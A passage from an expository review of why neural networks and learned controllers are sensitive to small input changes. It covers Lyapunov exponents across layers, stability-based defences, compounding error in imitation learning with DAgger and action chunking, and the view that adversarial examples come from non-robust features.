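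Haldar and colleagues also report an exception. Longer training did not improve robustness when they added batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs of each layer using averages over a batch of images. They attribute this to a change in which of the many possible solutions training favours. Batch normalisation is standard in image networks, including the ResNets in the experiments above, so even if the other results hold up, longer training alone would not solve the problem for many of the networks people use.

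## The view that layers amplify small differences

Leftover random weights can make even a two-layer network too steep, and image networks usually have many more layers. If every layer multiplied a small difference by 1.5, 16 layers would multiply it by about 660. Some researchers therefore compare deep networks to chaotic systems, in which tiny starting differences lead to very different outcomes. If the comparison holds, depth itself is a cause of adversarial examples.

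### Depth as time

A dynamical system is a rule that turns a state into the next state. A network fits this description if the layer number plays the role of time. The state at time 0 is the input x, and layer k turns the state hₖ₋₁ into

hₖ = Fₖ(hₖ₋₁).

An input's trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from it. A trajectory is stable if others that start close to it stay close, and unstable if they move away. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) gives a simple unstable example, in which each step doubles a number and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Starting at 0.37, this gives 0.74, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84. Starting at 0.38, it gives 0.76, 0.52, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. Measured on a circle where 1 meets 0, the gap doubles at each step and grows from 0.01 to 0.32 after five steps.

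Now suppose an attacker adds a small change δ₀ to a network's input. The first layer turns it into approximately J₁δ₀, where J₁ is the Jacobian of that layer. The second layer multiplies the result by its own Jacobian, and so on. After k layers the change is

δₖ ≈ Jₖ Jₖ₋₁ ⋯ J₁ δ₀.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The layer's Jacobian is its weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of the corresponding neuron's activation function. These slopes depend on the input, so the Jacobian differs from image to image.

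An attacker wants the change that grows most. The largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector is its largest singular value, written σ₁. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent turns this factor into an average rate per layer:

λₖ(x) = (1/k) · log σ₁(Jₖ ⋯ J₁).

If the exponent λ is positive, some small change to x grows by an average factor of e^λ per layer. If λ is negative, every small change has shrunk by the time it reaches layer k. Growth of 50% at every layer corresponds to an exponent of log 1.5, or about 0.41.

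The exponent has to be calculated from the product of all the layers' matrices, because the layers may stretch in different directions. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Each has a largest singular value of 2, but together they leave every change as it was. Multiplying the two values gives 4, which is a valid Lipschitz constant but four times the true growth.

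Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, point out where the analogy strains. A pendulum obeys the same law at every moment, but each layer has its own weights and may have a different number of neurons. The classical Lyapunov exponent is a limit over infinitely many steps, and under suitable conditions it is the same for nearly every starting point. A network has a fixed number of layers, so its exponent depends on the image. Training also adjusts the weights, which limits how much the differences grow. An exponent measured in one trained network therefore says little about what a deeper one would do. (The analogy is much closer for learned controllers, whose errors can grow over real time.)

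### Ridges along the decision boundary

Storm and colleagues first trained fully connected networks on 40,000 points in a plane, divided into two classes by a circle. All the networks reached at least 98% accuracy. In the deep, narrow ones, the points with high exponents formed a ridge along the decision boundary. The direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the boundary, so a small step across it changed the output much more than the same step well inside either class. Fluid dynamicists use similar ridges to find the lines that separate regions of a flow.

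As the networks got deeper, the ridge became sharper, but the total growth σ₁ on it levelled off. Storm and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires the output to change by about 1 between neighbouring training points on opposite sides of the boundary. If those points are 0.01 apart, a growth factor of about 100 is enough, whether the network has 10 layers or 100. Packing the training points more densely raised the level at which growth stopped, as expected if this explanation is right.

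They then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons on MNIST, where it reached 98.88% accuracy. To map the digits, they inserted a two-neuron layer just before the output and retrained only the last part of the network. The images formed ten clusters. Exponents were very small or negative in the middle of the clusters and clearly higher between them. Images with larger exponents were also misclassified more often, and the predictions of an ensemble of ten networks were less certain for them.

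Storm and colleagues also tracked the exponent during an attack that gradually changed a 9 until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent started low, rose as the image approached the boundary, and fell again on the other side. These images were not in the training set, so the ridge also exists between the digits the network was trained on.

This is good evidence that high exponents mark the boundary in such a network, but much weaker evidence that amplification causes adversarial examples. The attack path is drawn on a two-dimensional map that doesn't preserve distances between images, so it doesn't show whether the ridge was close to the original 9. The low exponents in the middle of the clusters count against amplification as the cause, because they mean that this network damps small changes to a typical digit or barely amplifies them.

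The ridges also fade as the layers get wider. The exponent becomes nearly the same everywhere, and the boundary no longer stands out. With enough neurons, even random hidden weights spread the inputs out so well that training the output layer alone can separate the classes. Storm and colleagues confirmed that the error of such a partly trained network falls with width. They suggest that networks that separate classes in this way may differ in their vulnerability to attacks, but they did not test this. Layers of 20 neurons are tiny compared with those in practical image networks, so it is unclear how much of what was found about ridges applies to those networks.

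### Growth in deeper networks

Kent tested the prediction about depth more directly, using networks trained on Food-101, a dataset of food photographs in 101 classes. The attack takes five gradient steps, each meant to move the network's output further from its original value, with the size of the perturbation held fixed. In ResNet-18, a standard residual network with 18 layers, the difference between the original and attacked states grew roughly exponentially through the network. By the output it was about 747 times its original size, an average exponent of ln(747) ÷ 18, or 0.37, per layer.

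The factor of 747 depends on how one measures length. Kent uses the root mean square of the entries, which divides out the number of dimensions. Because the network has far fewer outputs than inputs, this measure gives a higher ratio than ordinary Euclidean length does. If the photographs had the usual 224×224 pixels, Euclidean length would grow by a factor of only about 19, and the exponent would be about 0.16.

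To compare networks, Kent defines a susceptibility ratio, the geometric mean of this growth over many images and attack sizes. The ratio is 781 for ResNet-18, 791 for ResNet-34, 854 for ResNet-50, 893 for ResNet-101 and 847 for ResNet-152. If the exponent had stayed at 0.37 per layer, the ratio for 152 layers would have been about 10²⁴. It rose by only 8% from 18 to 152 layers, so the average exponent per layer fell by almost nine-tenths. Kent acknowledges that this limits the exponential model.

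Residual networks might be a special case, because each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Kent therefore also built plain convolutional networks and measured them both with random weights on random noise and after training on photographs. The versions with 32 channels (filters per layer) gave these ratios:

| Convolutional layers | Random weights, noise as input | Trained weights, photographs as input |
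|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1,470 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 2,144 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 2,361 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 |

With random weights, the ratio does grow roughly exponentially up to 32 layers. After training, it rises quickly at first and then flattens. Kent can't explain why it drops at 64 layers in both columns. Using more channels made little consistent difference.

The first row is the hardest to explain by depth. A trained network with two convolutional layers already has a ratio of 579, and going from 2 to 32 layers multiplies it by only about 5.5. Most of the sensitivity therefore seems to come from training, although the comparison isn't clean because Kent changed the inputs at the same time. When attacked, the two-layer network also lost accuracy much as the ResNets did.

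Networks with higher ratios tended to have lower accuracy after an attack of size 0.01, with a correlation of −0.91. The ratio therefore seems relevant to how vulnerable a network is, at least to this attack. But an attack with five gradient steps is weak, and a stronger one might change both the ratios and the accuracies.

### Same boundary, different sensitivity

The choice of where in the network to measure the exponent also matters. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove this for a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs in each of two equally common classes follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best boundary is the plane halfway between the two class means. For an input at a signed distance r from this plane, the probability of the second class is

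p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αr)),

where α is the distance between the means divided by σ². A network that minimises the cross-entropy loss perfectly would output exactly this probability. Its slope is α·p·(1 − p), which is largest on the boundary.

Suppose the means are 4 apart and σ is 1, so that α = 4. On the boundary, p is 0.5 and the slope is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. At a class mean, 2 units away, the slope is about 0.0013. A map of the slope would show a ridge along the boundary about 750 times as high as at the class means.

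The network computes the probability from a score called the logit, which here is 4r. The logit's slope is 4 everywhere, so a map of its sensitivity would be flat. The logit is zero exactly where the probability is 0.5, so the logit and probability maps describe the same classifier, with the same boundary and errors.

The choice between logit and probability matters when estimating how far an attacker must move an input. A common estimate takes the difference between the output's current value and its value at the boundary, then divides by the output's slope. At a class mean, the logit gives 8 ÷ 4 = 2, which is correct, while the probability gives about 0.5 ÷ 0.0013, or more than 370. The probability's slope is small there only because the probability is already so close to 0 or 1. Croce and Hein found that PGD attacks can fail against very confident networks for the same reason.

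The loss function also matters. If the network instead minimises the squared error against targets of +1 and −1, its logit becomes tanh(2r), whose slope is 2 on the boundary and about 0.003 at the class means, so the ridge reappears. Storm and colleagues trained their networks on the plane with squared error, so the choice of loss may have contributed to the ridges they found.

With three classes, the sensitivity of the probabilities can even be lower on part of the boundary than just beside it. Panahi and colleagues show that this happens where two classes tie and the third is almost as likely. For three equally spaced Gaussian classes, it happens when the tied classes each have a probability between 1/3 and about 0.38. They trained a small network on such data, and its sensitivity was lower where they predicted.

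Hidden layers are even harder to interpret. Panahi and colleagues construct a network with two hidden values and an output layer that uses only one of them. On the boundary, the largest stretching of the hidden values is 1.01. One unit away it is 2.04, but most of that is in the value the output layer ignores, and the part that affects the answer is only 0.42. A large exponent in a hidden layer therefore does not prove that an attacker can change the label there.

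### Limiting each layer

If amplification causes the problem, networks trained to amplify less should be harder to attack. Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, limit how much each layer can stretch a difference. They use methods from control theory, which engineers use to keep systems close to their intended behaviour despite disturbances. Training penalises the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is its largest singular value. The limit can differ between layers, and the first and last layers matter most in their analysis. Their earlier paper, *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), considered an attacker who can only add the same constant to every input value.

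They claim to bound how much a difference can grow through the whole network, and conclude that an attack's success doesn't depend on depth. The bound appears to be wrong. In one three-layer MNIST network, each layer can multiply a difference by at most 1.83, and the stated formula then limits growth across the network to a factor of 1.38. But three layers that each multiply a positive signal by 1.3 would stay within the limit for each layer and together multiply it by 2.2.

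The measurements by Rahnama and colleagues also exceed the bound. An attack with an L2 size of 0.1 changed the output of this network by 0.244 on average, while the formula gives a maximum of 0.138. They report a bound of 0.435, which results from using the attack size instead of its square in the formula. The conclusion about depth is therefore unproven.

The training method may still help. The same attack changed the output of an ordinary network by 1.233, about five times as much. On CIFAR-10, an AlexNet (an early deep image network) trained with these limits kept at least 73% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack of L2 size 0.1, and at least 63% at 0.4. An earlier method, tested with fewer attack steps, kept 62% at 0.1. Both attack sizes are below RobustBench's standard of 0.5, and fixed-step PGD can overstate robustness.

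The gain on ImageNet was small. At size 0.1, a ResNet-50 with the limits classified 61% of attacked images correctly, compared with 57% for the ordinary one. This attack took only one gradient step.

### Neural ODEs and Lyapunov training

Control theory offers more tools for systems that change continuously. A residual network computes each state by adding a correction to the previous one, hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + f(hₖ₋₁), which is also how a computer approximates a differential equation in small steps. A neural ODE (for "ordinary differential equation") replaces the separate layers with a continuous flow,

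dh/dt = f(h, t),

where f is itself a neural network. To classify an input, a computer follows this flow up to a fixed end time and reads off the answer.

Ordinary training checks only the answer at the end. Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, also train the path. They use an idea from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov: to prove that a system settles down, find a quantity V that always decreases along its trajectories. Their V is the classification loss that the network would have if it stopped and answered at time t. They require

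dV/dt ≤ −κV,

which implies that V falls at least as fast as e^(−κt). During training, a penalty applies wherever a state violates this condition. One version of the method tests the condition at randomly chosen states and times, so that training doesn't have to follow the whole flow.

They derive a robustness guarantee from this. If the loss on the clean image is δ at the end of the flow, the answer stays correct for every L-infinity perturbation of size ε as long as

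δ ≤ log 2 − (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)),

where L is a Lipschitz constant of the system. With κ = 1 and a clean loss of zero, a guarantee at ε = 8/255 requires L to be below about 35. Fast convergence is therefore not enough if L is large.

In these networks, the state starts at zero for every image. A ResNet-18 processes the image and sets the parameters of the flow. The Lyapunov condition pulls different states towards the right answer for a given image, but it doesn't directly stop the ResNet-18 from amplifying a small change to the image and producing a different flow.

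Under a PGD attack at 8/255, the random-sampling version raised the accuracy of neural ODEs from 24.3% to 41.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.1% to 53.7% on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 7.2% to 8.9% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images also improved slightly. A second version, which follows the flow during training and suits larger states, did not improve accuracy at 8/255 on any of the three datasets.

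These gains may be overstated. The attack was probably weak, because an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 23.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the same test, and undefended networks usually lose nearly all their accuracy at this budget. A more stable network should also resist both kinds of attack better, but L2 accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 61.1% to 61.8% at a budget of about 0.5. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues may have found a real improvement, but a test with AutoAttack would be much more convincing.

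Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, penalise large exponents directly. They trained small neural ODEs to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. The flow ran from time 0 to time 10, and ridges of high exponents again followed the decision boundary closely. The crescents were straightened out mostly in the early part of the flow.

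Penalising the exponents over the whole flow lowered them almost everywhere but hardly changed the classifications, because the output layer compensated by amplifying more. In one model, penalising only the first two time units removed the ridge near the centre and widened the strip in which the network gives both classes a probability close to 0.5. The model still separated the data. The early penalty also takes less computation, which grows with the square of the time the penalty covers.

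Kuehn and Wöhrer call the result more robust, but they ran no attack and report no robust accuracy. With a wider strip of uncertainty, the network makes fewer confident mistakes near the boundary, which helps if a person or another program checks the uncertain cases. If the network must always choose a label, the label still flips where the probability crosses 0.5, and widening the strip on both sides doesn't necessarily move that line.

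Kuehn and Wöhrer try to flatten the ridge, but Panahi and colleagues propose nearly the opposite. They fine-tune a network so that its hidden layers stretch differences most on the boundary and less on either side. Before fine-tuning on a similar set of crescents, the hidden layers stretched differences more at 19.2% of test points than at the nearest boundary point. Afterwards, the share was 0.12%, and accuracy barely changed. The drop shows that training can move sensitivity around, but it doesn't measure how far an attacker has to move an input.

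### Steepness close to the data

A classifier must react to some changes in its input to tell the classes apart, so the network shouldn't be flattened everywhere. Steep regions, where a small change in the input changes the output a lot, do no harm far from the data. Elsewhere, the harm depends on how close they are to real images and whether they are steeper than the task requires.

Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are 10 units apart in L2 distance, and the network's score must go from −5 for the cat to +5 for the dog. An average slope of 1 is enough, and a boundary halfway between them would be 5 units from each picture. But the attacks on CIFAR-10 by Shamir and colleagues moved images by only about 0.3. A score of 5 can fall to zero over that distance only if the slope averages about 17.

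Depth makes such a steep slope easy to reach. If each of 18 layers enlarged a change in the right direction by 17%, the change would grow by a factor of about 17 in total. No single layer would look unusual, and limiting any one of them would have little effect. This is the strongest argument for the amplification view, because it explains how a deep network can become much steeper than it needs to be. It doesn't explain why training leaves the steep part so close to the images, when the score could change slowly over the whole distance between the classes.

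We can't answer this question from the exponent alone, because multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 raises σ₁ tenfold at the output but leaves every label and the distance to every boundary unchanged. A useful measure has to compare the slope with the margin, which is the correct label's lead over the next one. Kent does this by dividing the distance between the output and the nearest tie by the susceptibility ratio, and notes that the result substantially overestimates how far an attacker must move the input. The ratio is an average over images and attacks, while robustness depends on the worst case.

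Shallow models also have adversarial examples. They occur in linear classifiers and two-layer networks, and among Kent's trained networks, the one with two convolutional layers was about as fragile as the much deeper ResNets. Amplification is probably part of the mechanism in deep networks, but something else must determine which directions they amplify near the data. They may amplify directions that the training images never covered. They may also have learned to amplify certain directions because those directions carried information that helped during training.

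## Learned controllers that carry themselves outside their training data

A learned controller's output affects its later inputs, unlike an image classifier's. If a program steers a car slightly too far to the left, the camera takes its next image from slightly further left. If every training drive stayed in the middle of the lane, that image is a little unlike the training data, and the next steering command may be worse. This process, which researchers call compounding error, can eventually take the car off the road, even though nobody attacked it and no single command was far wrong.

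### Open loop and closed loop

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Write xₜ for the state of a system at step t, such as a car's position and speed, and uₜ for the action. The system's dynamics f give the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ).

A system runs in open loop if its actions are fixed in advance, and in closed loop if a policy chooses each action after observing the current state. A broomstick standing on someone's palm is unstable in open loop because it falls over under almost any fixed sequence of hand movements. A practised person can keep it upright by reacting to how it tips, so the closed loop is stable.

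Incremental stability means that two runs of the same system move towards each other. In the strong, exponential form, there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, satisfy

‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ C·ρᵗ⁻¹·‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C·Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ·‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖,

where k runs from 1 to t − 1. A difference may grow at first, by a factor of up to C, but its effect then fades exponentially. For a closed loop, u stands for disturbances added to the policy's own actions.

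Suppose a car's distance from the centre line follows x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), and an expert driver steers by u = −0.3x. The closed loop then multiplies any deviation by 0.9 at each step. A learned policy copies the driver but adds 0.01 to every action, so that

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + 0.01.

Starting from zero, the deviation after 50 steps is 0.01 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ÷ 0.1, or about 0.1, and it never exceeds 0.1. If another policy makes the same error of 0.01 but doesn't react to x, the factor is 1.2 instead of 0.9, and the deviation after 50 steps is about 455.

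Demonstrations may not show which of these policies is better. An expert who starts exactly on the centre line stays there and always outputs zero, which fits u = −0.3x and u = 0 equally well. The two policies would also get the same score on held-out demonstrations, because they differ only when x is not 0, and x is always 0 in this data, just as the corner pixels of MNIST are always black.

### Training on the learner's own states

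The simplest way to train a policy from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on the expert's states and actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its worst-case loss grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and each step adds at most 1 to the loss. At each of T steps, a mistake may take the policy off the expert's path, and it may then get every remaining step wrong. The extra loss can therefore be on the order of T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, whereas 100 separate inputs from the expert's distribution would produce 0.1 mistakes on average.

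*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen that comes within about a factor of two of this bound. A program predicts a sequence using its own previous output. Its expected number of mistakes is the same as if each error made all later outputs wrong until another error reversed it. With the same ε and T, the program makes about 4.7 mistakes on average.

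Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts with behaviour cloning. It then runs the learned policy, records the states it reaches, and asks the expert for the right action in each. It adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the policy on all the data, and repeats the cycle. Given enough cycles and a policy class that can fit the expert's answers with error ε, the extra cost is about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, but if a single mistake wrecks the car, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than for behaviour cloning.

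Ross and colleagues tested DAgger by training a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. Training on more of the human expert's laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, each cycle added one lap of about 1,000 images, and after 15 cycles the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy often got stuck when Mario stood right against one. DAgger added that situation to the training data, so its policies learned to get free.

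DAgger's gain was much smaller where earlier outputs made up only a small part of the input. It raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5% in a program that read handwritten words letter by letter, using each guess to help identify the next letter.

DAgger requires running a bad policy and having an expert label the states it reaches. Running such a policy does little harm in a game but may be dangerous in a real car.

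### Why continuous actions are harder

The T²ε bound counts an action as wrong if it differs from the expert's at all. This works for discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, because a policy can often match them exactly. But it also counts a steering angle of 0.5001 as wrong when the expert chose 0.5, although the difference may be harmless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner can estimate a well-behaved function on an interval to within about 1/n from n exact examples and still have an ε of 1, which makes the bound useless.

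For discrete actions, theoretical guarantees can be much stronger. For behaviour cloning with a log loss, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a bound that grows only linearly with task length, assuming the learner can represent the expert exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that this assumption matters. Behaviour cloning depended strongly on task length in its experiments, while earlier experiments with learners that could represent the expert had found little dependence.

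Simchowitz and colleagues show that continuous actions can be exponentially worse, even under conditions that look safe. The dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the system is exponentially incrementally stable both in open loop and in closed loop with the expert. The learner gets n demonstrations of H steps each but doesn't know the dynamics and can't experiment. It must return a "simple" policy, one that uses only the current state, responds smoothly to it, and adds either no noise or noise with the same distribution in every state.

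They construct a family of such problems in which some learner achieves an error of order εₙ on the expert's states. When any simple policy runs by itself, however, its expected error in at least one problem of the family is at least a constant times

min( 1.05ᴴ·εₙ , 1/(ML²) ),

where L and M bound how steep and how curved the policy is. Over 200 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 17,000. The result holds for every learning algorithm that works only from demonstrations, including ones that know the cost function.

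The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite reactions. With one choice of its parameter, and with p and q for the two coordinates of the state, they are:

| | Next p | Next q |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.5p + 0.75q + u₁ | −0.75p + u₂ |
| System B | −0.875p + 0.75q + u₁ | u₂ |

Both systems are stable without control input. In system A, p would grow by half at each step on its own, but its coupling with q pulls it back. The demonstrations start at p = 0, and in both systems the expert applies u₁ = −0.75q, which keeps p at zero. A learner therefore can't tell from the demonstrations which system is the real one or how the expert would react if p were not zero.

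Near zero, a smooth imitator that matches these demonstrations must apply roughly u₁ = a·p − 0.75q, where a is a guess. The second term cancels the coupling, so p becomes (1.5 + a)·p in system A and (−0.875 + a)·p in system B. A is stable only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and B only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of a stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, still multiplies the size of p by about 1.19 at each step, or by about 5,400 over 50 steps.

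The full construction adds a region where the expert follows a nonlinear function. The learner can only estimate this function, and its small error there pushes p away from zero. The learner could avoid the instability by not copying −0.75q, but then it would be clearly wrong on the demonstrated states.

Ignoring a direction that the data don't cover is not always safe. Shrinking the leftover random weights helped in the experiments of Melamed and colleagues, because changes along a direction can't affect the output of a network that ignores it. But in system A, a controller that ignores p (a = 0) leaves p growing by half at each step.

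Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies with ordinary behaviour cloning on their hard system. During training, the policies' error on held-out demonstrations fell, but their error when controlling the system rose. Over a long run, even random actions did better than the learned policies, because the system is stable without control.

The theorem only shows that such problems exist, and problems with real robots may rarely resemble them. It also depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, because a learner that knew them could restrict itself to policies that stabilise the system. But if the system may be unstable in open loop, the factor becomes 2ᴴ, and it applies to every kind of policy when the space has high enough dimension.

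Rounding every action to a grid would make the problem discrete, but the rounding errors affect the controller's later inputs and can also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* therefore tries to limit these errors.

### Richer policies, chunks and noise

Policies that aren't simple can sometimes avoid the trap. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a system that multiplies x by either ρ or −ρ at each step, with ρ > 1 and the sign unknown, and then adds the action u. Any fixed linear reaction leaves at least one case unstable. A policy that alternates between u = −ρx and u = ρx brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two actions cancels it exactly. Choosing between them at random also usually works, although x keeps growing in unlucky runs.

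In their simulations, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning. A diffusion policy generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value. Action chunking, which many robot systems use, helped further. A chunking policy computes several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why this could help. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% per step in open loop, but the policy's reaction may enlarge it tenfold each time the policy observes the state. If the policy reacts at every step, the deviation can grow ninefold per step. If it reacts only every 22 steps, the deviation shrinks to less than a tenth of its size between reactions, which more than offsets the enlargement.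 They prove that with long enough chunks, the error over a run is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the run. The chunks must contain actions that would stabilise some simulated system, but that system needn't resemble the real one.

This depends on the real system being stable in open loop, and the experimental results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with that. On tool_hang, a simulated robot-arm task, success rose sharply when the policy carried out slightly longer chunks. Predicting long chunks mattered much less than carrying them out. Low-level controllers move the arm to each commanded position, which makes the system close to stable in their analysis. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such controllers, chunking failed badly.

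For unstable systems, they recommend broadening the data by adding noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, while recording the actions the expert intended. The demonstrations then include small deviations and the expert's corrections. If half of the runs are noisy and half are clean, the error over T steps is at most about T/σ² times the error on the combined data, where σ is the size of the noise. This bound assumes that the expert's closed loop is stable and that the dynamics and policies are smooth. It doesn't contradict the 2ᴴ result, which assumes that the learner gets only undisturbed demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger, even though it doesn't run the learned policy to collect data, as DAgger does.

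Random noise was nearly useless for training image classifiers against attacks, but it works here because the noise passes through the controlled system before it appears in the data. The system amplifies the noise most in the directions where the policy's own errors would also grow, so those directions get the most training examples. Noise added to pixels isn't concentrated in this way. HalfCheetah also has only six action values to disturb, far fewer than the number of pixel values in a photograph.

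Researchers still dispute whether stability is the main reason chunking succeeds on robots. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested policies that compute a new action at every step but base it on an old observation. Across 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, these delayed policies matched or exceeded chunking. The human's current action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but they attribute some of its benefit to training one network to predict actions at many delays, which makes the network work like an ensemble of policies.

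*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the stability condition directly on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal disturbed a single action by about the policy's typical error and measured how the resulting deviation changed, usually over 24 steps. The results were unclear for most states. Among the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy react at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. In the demonstrations for three of the tasks, the median growth rate was between 0.009 and 0.017 per step, which compounds to about 24% to 50% over 24 steps.

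These results count against a simple version of Zhang and colleagues' explanation, in which the robot damps out each error before the next observation. They don't refute the theorem's condition, because exponential stability allows a deviation to grow at first. Goyal found that most of the growth comes early, and 24 steps may be too few to observe the decay. Still, stability that takes many steps to shrink a deviation offers little protection when chunks last only eight steps, as they did for some of the policies he tested.

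### Models that forecast from unfamiliar states

Feedback can also carry a model outside its training data when there is no controller. A model that predicts a physical system one step at a time uses each prediction as the input for the next. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate x − x³. From any positive start it settles at +1, and from any negative start at −1. These end states are called attractors, and the starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin. A model trained only on positive starts can reproduce every trajectory from them perfectly and still send every negative start to −3 instead of −1.

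*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) proves a general version of this. From starting states where the model settles on a different attractor from the real system, its long-run statistics are wrong, and the total error over a basin of such states is proportional to the basin's volume. Even a stable model can fail this way, because stability keeps errors from growing but doesn't make an untested prediction correct. In the example, two forecasts from nearby negative starting points move closer together, but both end in the wrong place.

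Changed conditions cause similar problems. A system may pass a tipping point and behave in ways absent from the training data, and forecasters usually have to retrain their models on data from the new regime. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) traces this limit to mismatches between the structure of the models and the typical properties of physical systems, and reports that models with a better-suited structure predicted new regimes accurately without retraining. If this result holds more widely, correct assumptions built into a model can replace some of the missing data, at least when its designers know what kind of system they are modeling.

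### Time steps compared with layers

Zhang and colleagues analyse controllers with the same kind of product of Jacobians that describes how a change passes through a network's layers. Let δₜ be the difference between the learned policy's state and the expert's at step t. For small differences,

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (Aₜ + BₜKₜ)·δₜ + Bₜeₜ.

Aₜ and Bₜ are the Jacobians of the dynamics with respect to the state and the action, Kₜ is the Jacobian of the learned policy, and eₜ is the policy's error at the expert's state. Over many steps the matrices in brackets multiply together, as the layers' matrices do. Every factor includes Kₜ, so a policy that reacts badly can make even a stable system unstable. The policy also adds a new error at every step, whereas an attacker changes only the input to a classifier.

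These errors can cause failure without an attacker choosing them, although an opponent can also steer a policy into unfamiliar states, as attackers have done with Go-playing programs. Repeated multiplication makes the error grow fastest in the dangerous direction. If each step multiplies the error by 1.2 in one direction and by 0.9 in another, an error that starts with equal parts in both is about 1.8 million times larger in the first direction than in the second after 50 steps. Random changes to an image can be 388 times less effective than adversarial ones against a linear classifier, but in this loop a disadvantage of that size would delay the damage by only about 33 steps.

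Training also affects the two products differently. A classifier's loss depends on the output of its last layer, so gradient descent can reduce amplification that causes errors on the training images. This may be why Kent found less growth per layer in deeper trained networks. Behaviour cloning scores each action separately, in states the expert reached, so its loss doesn't include the product over time and nothing in the training keeps that product small.

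## The view that the fault lies in the features a network learns

A network may react to a tiny change because the change carries real information about the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain many patterns that people can't see but that predict the label well, even on new images. A small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Unlike random weights that training never touched, or errors that grow through feedback, the patterns improve a network's accuracy. Training only for accuracy doesn't discourage a network from using them, so on this account it would have adversarial examples even if training worked perfectly. A newer account is that adversarial examples result from overlaps between features, which arise when a network stores many of them in few dimensions.

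### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the training distribution. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful for some ρ > 0 if

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

which means that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is robust if, for some γ > 0, it stays correlated with the label even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

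E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but doesn't meet the second condition for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore push its correlation with the label below zero.

For example, suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values, each equal to 0.03·y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where y is the label, +1 or −1. The sign of one pixel value gives the right class only 51.2% of the time. The sum of all the values has a mean of 300y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, and its correlation with the label is 0.95. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.06 against the label, a change far smaller than the noise, moves the sum by 600 and changes the correlation to −0.95.

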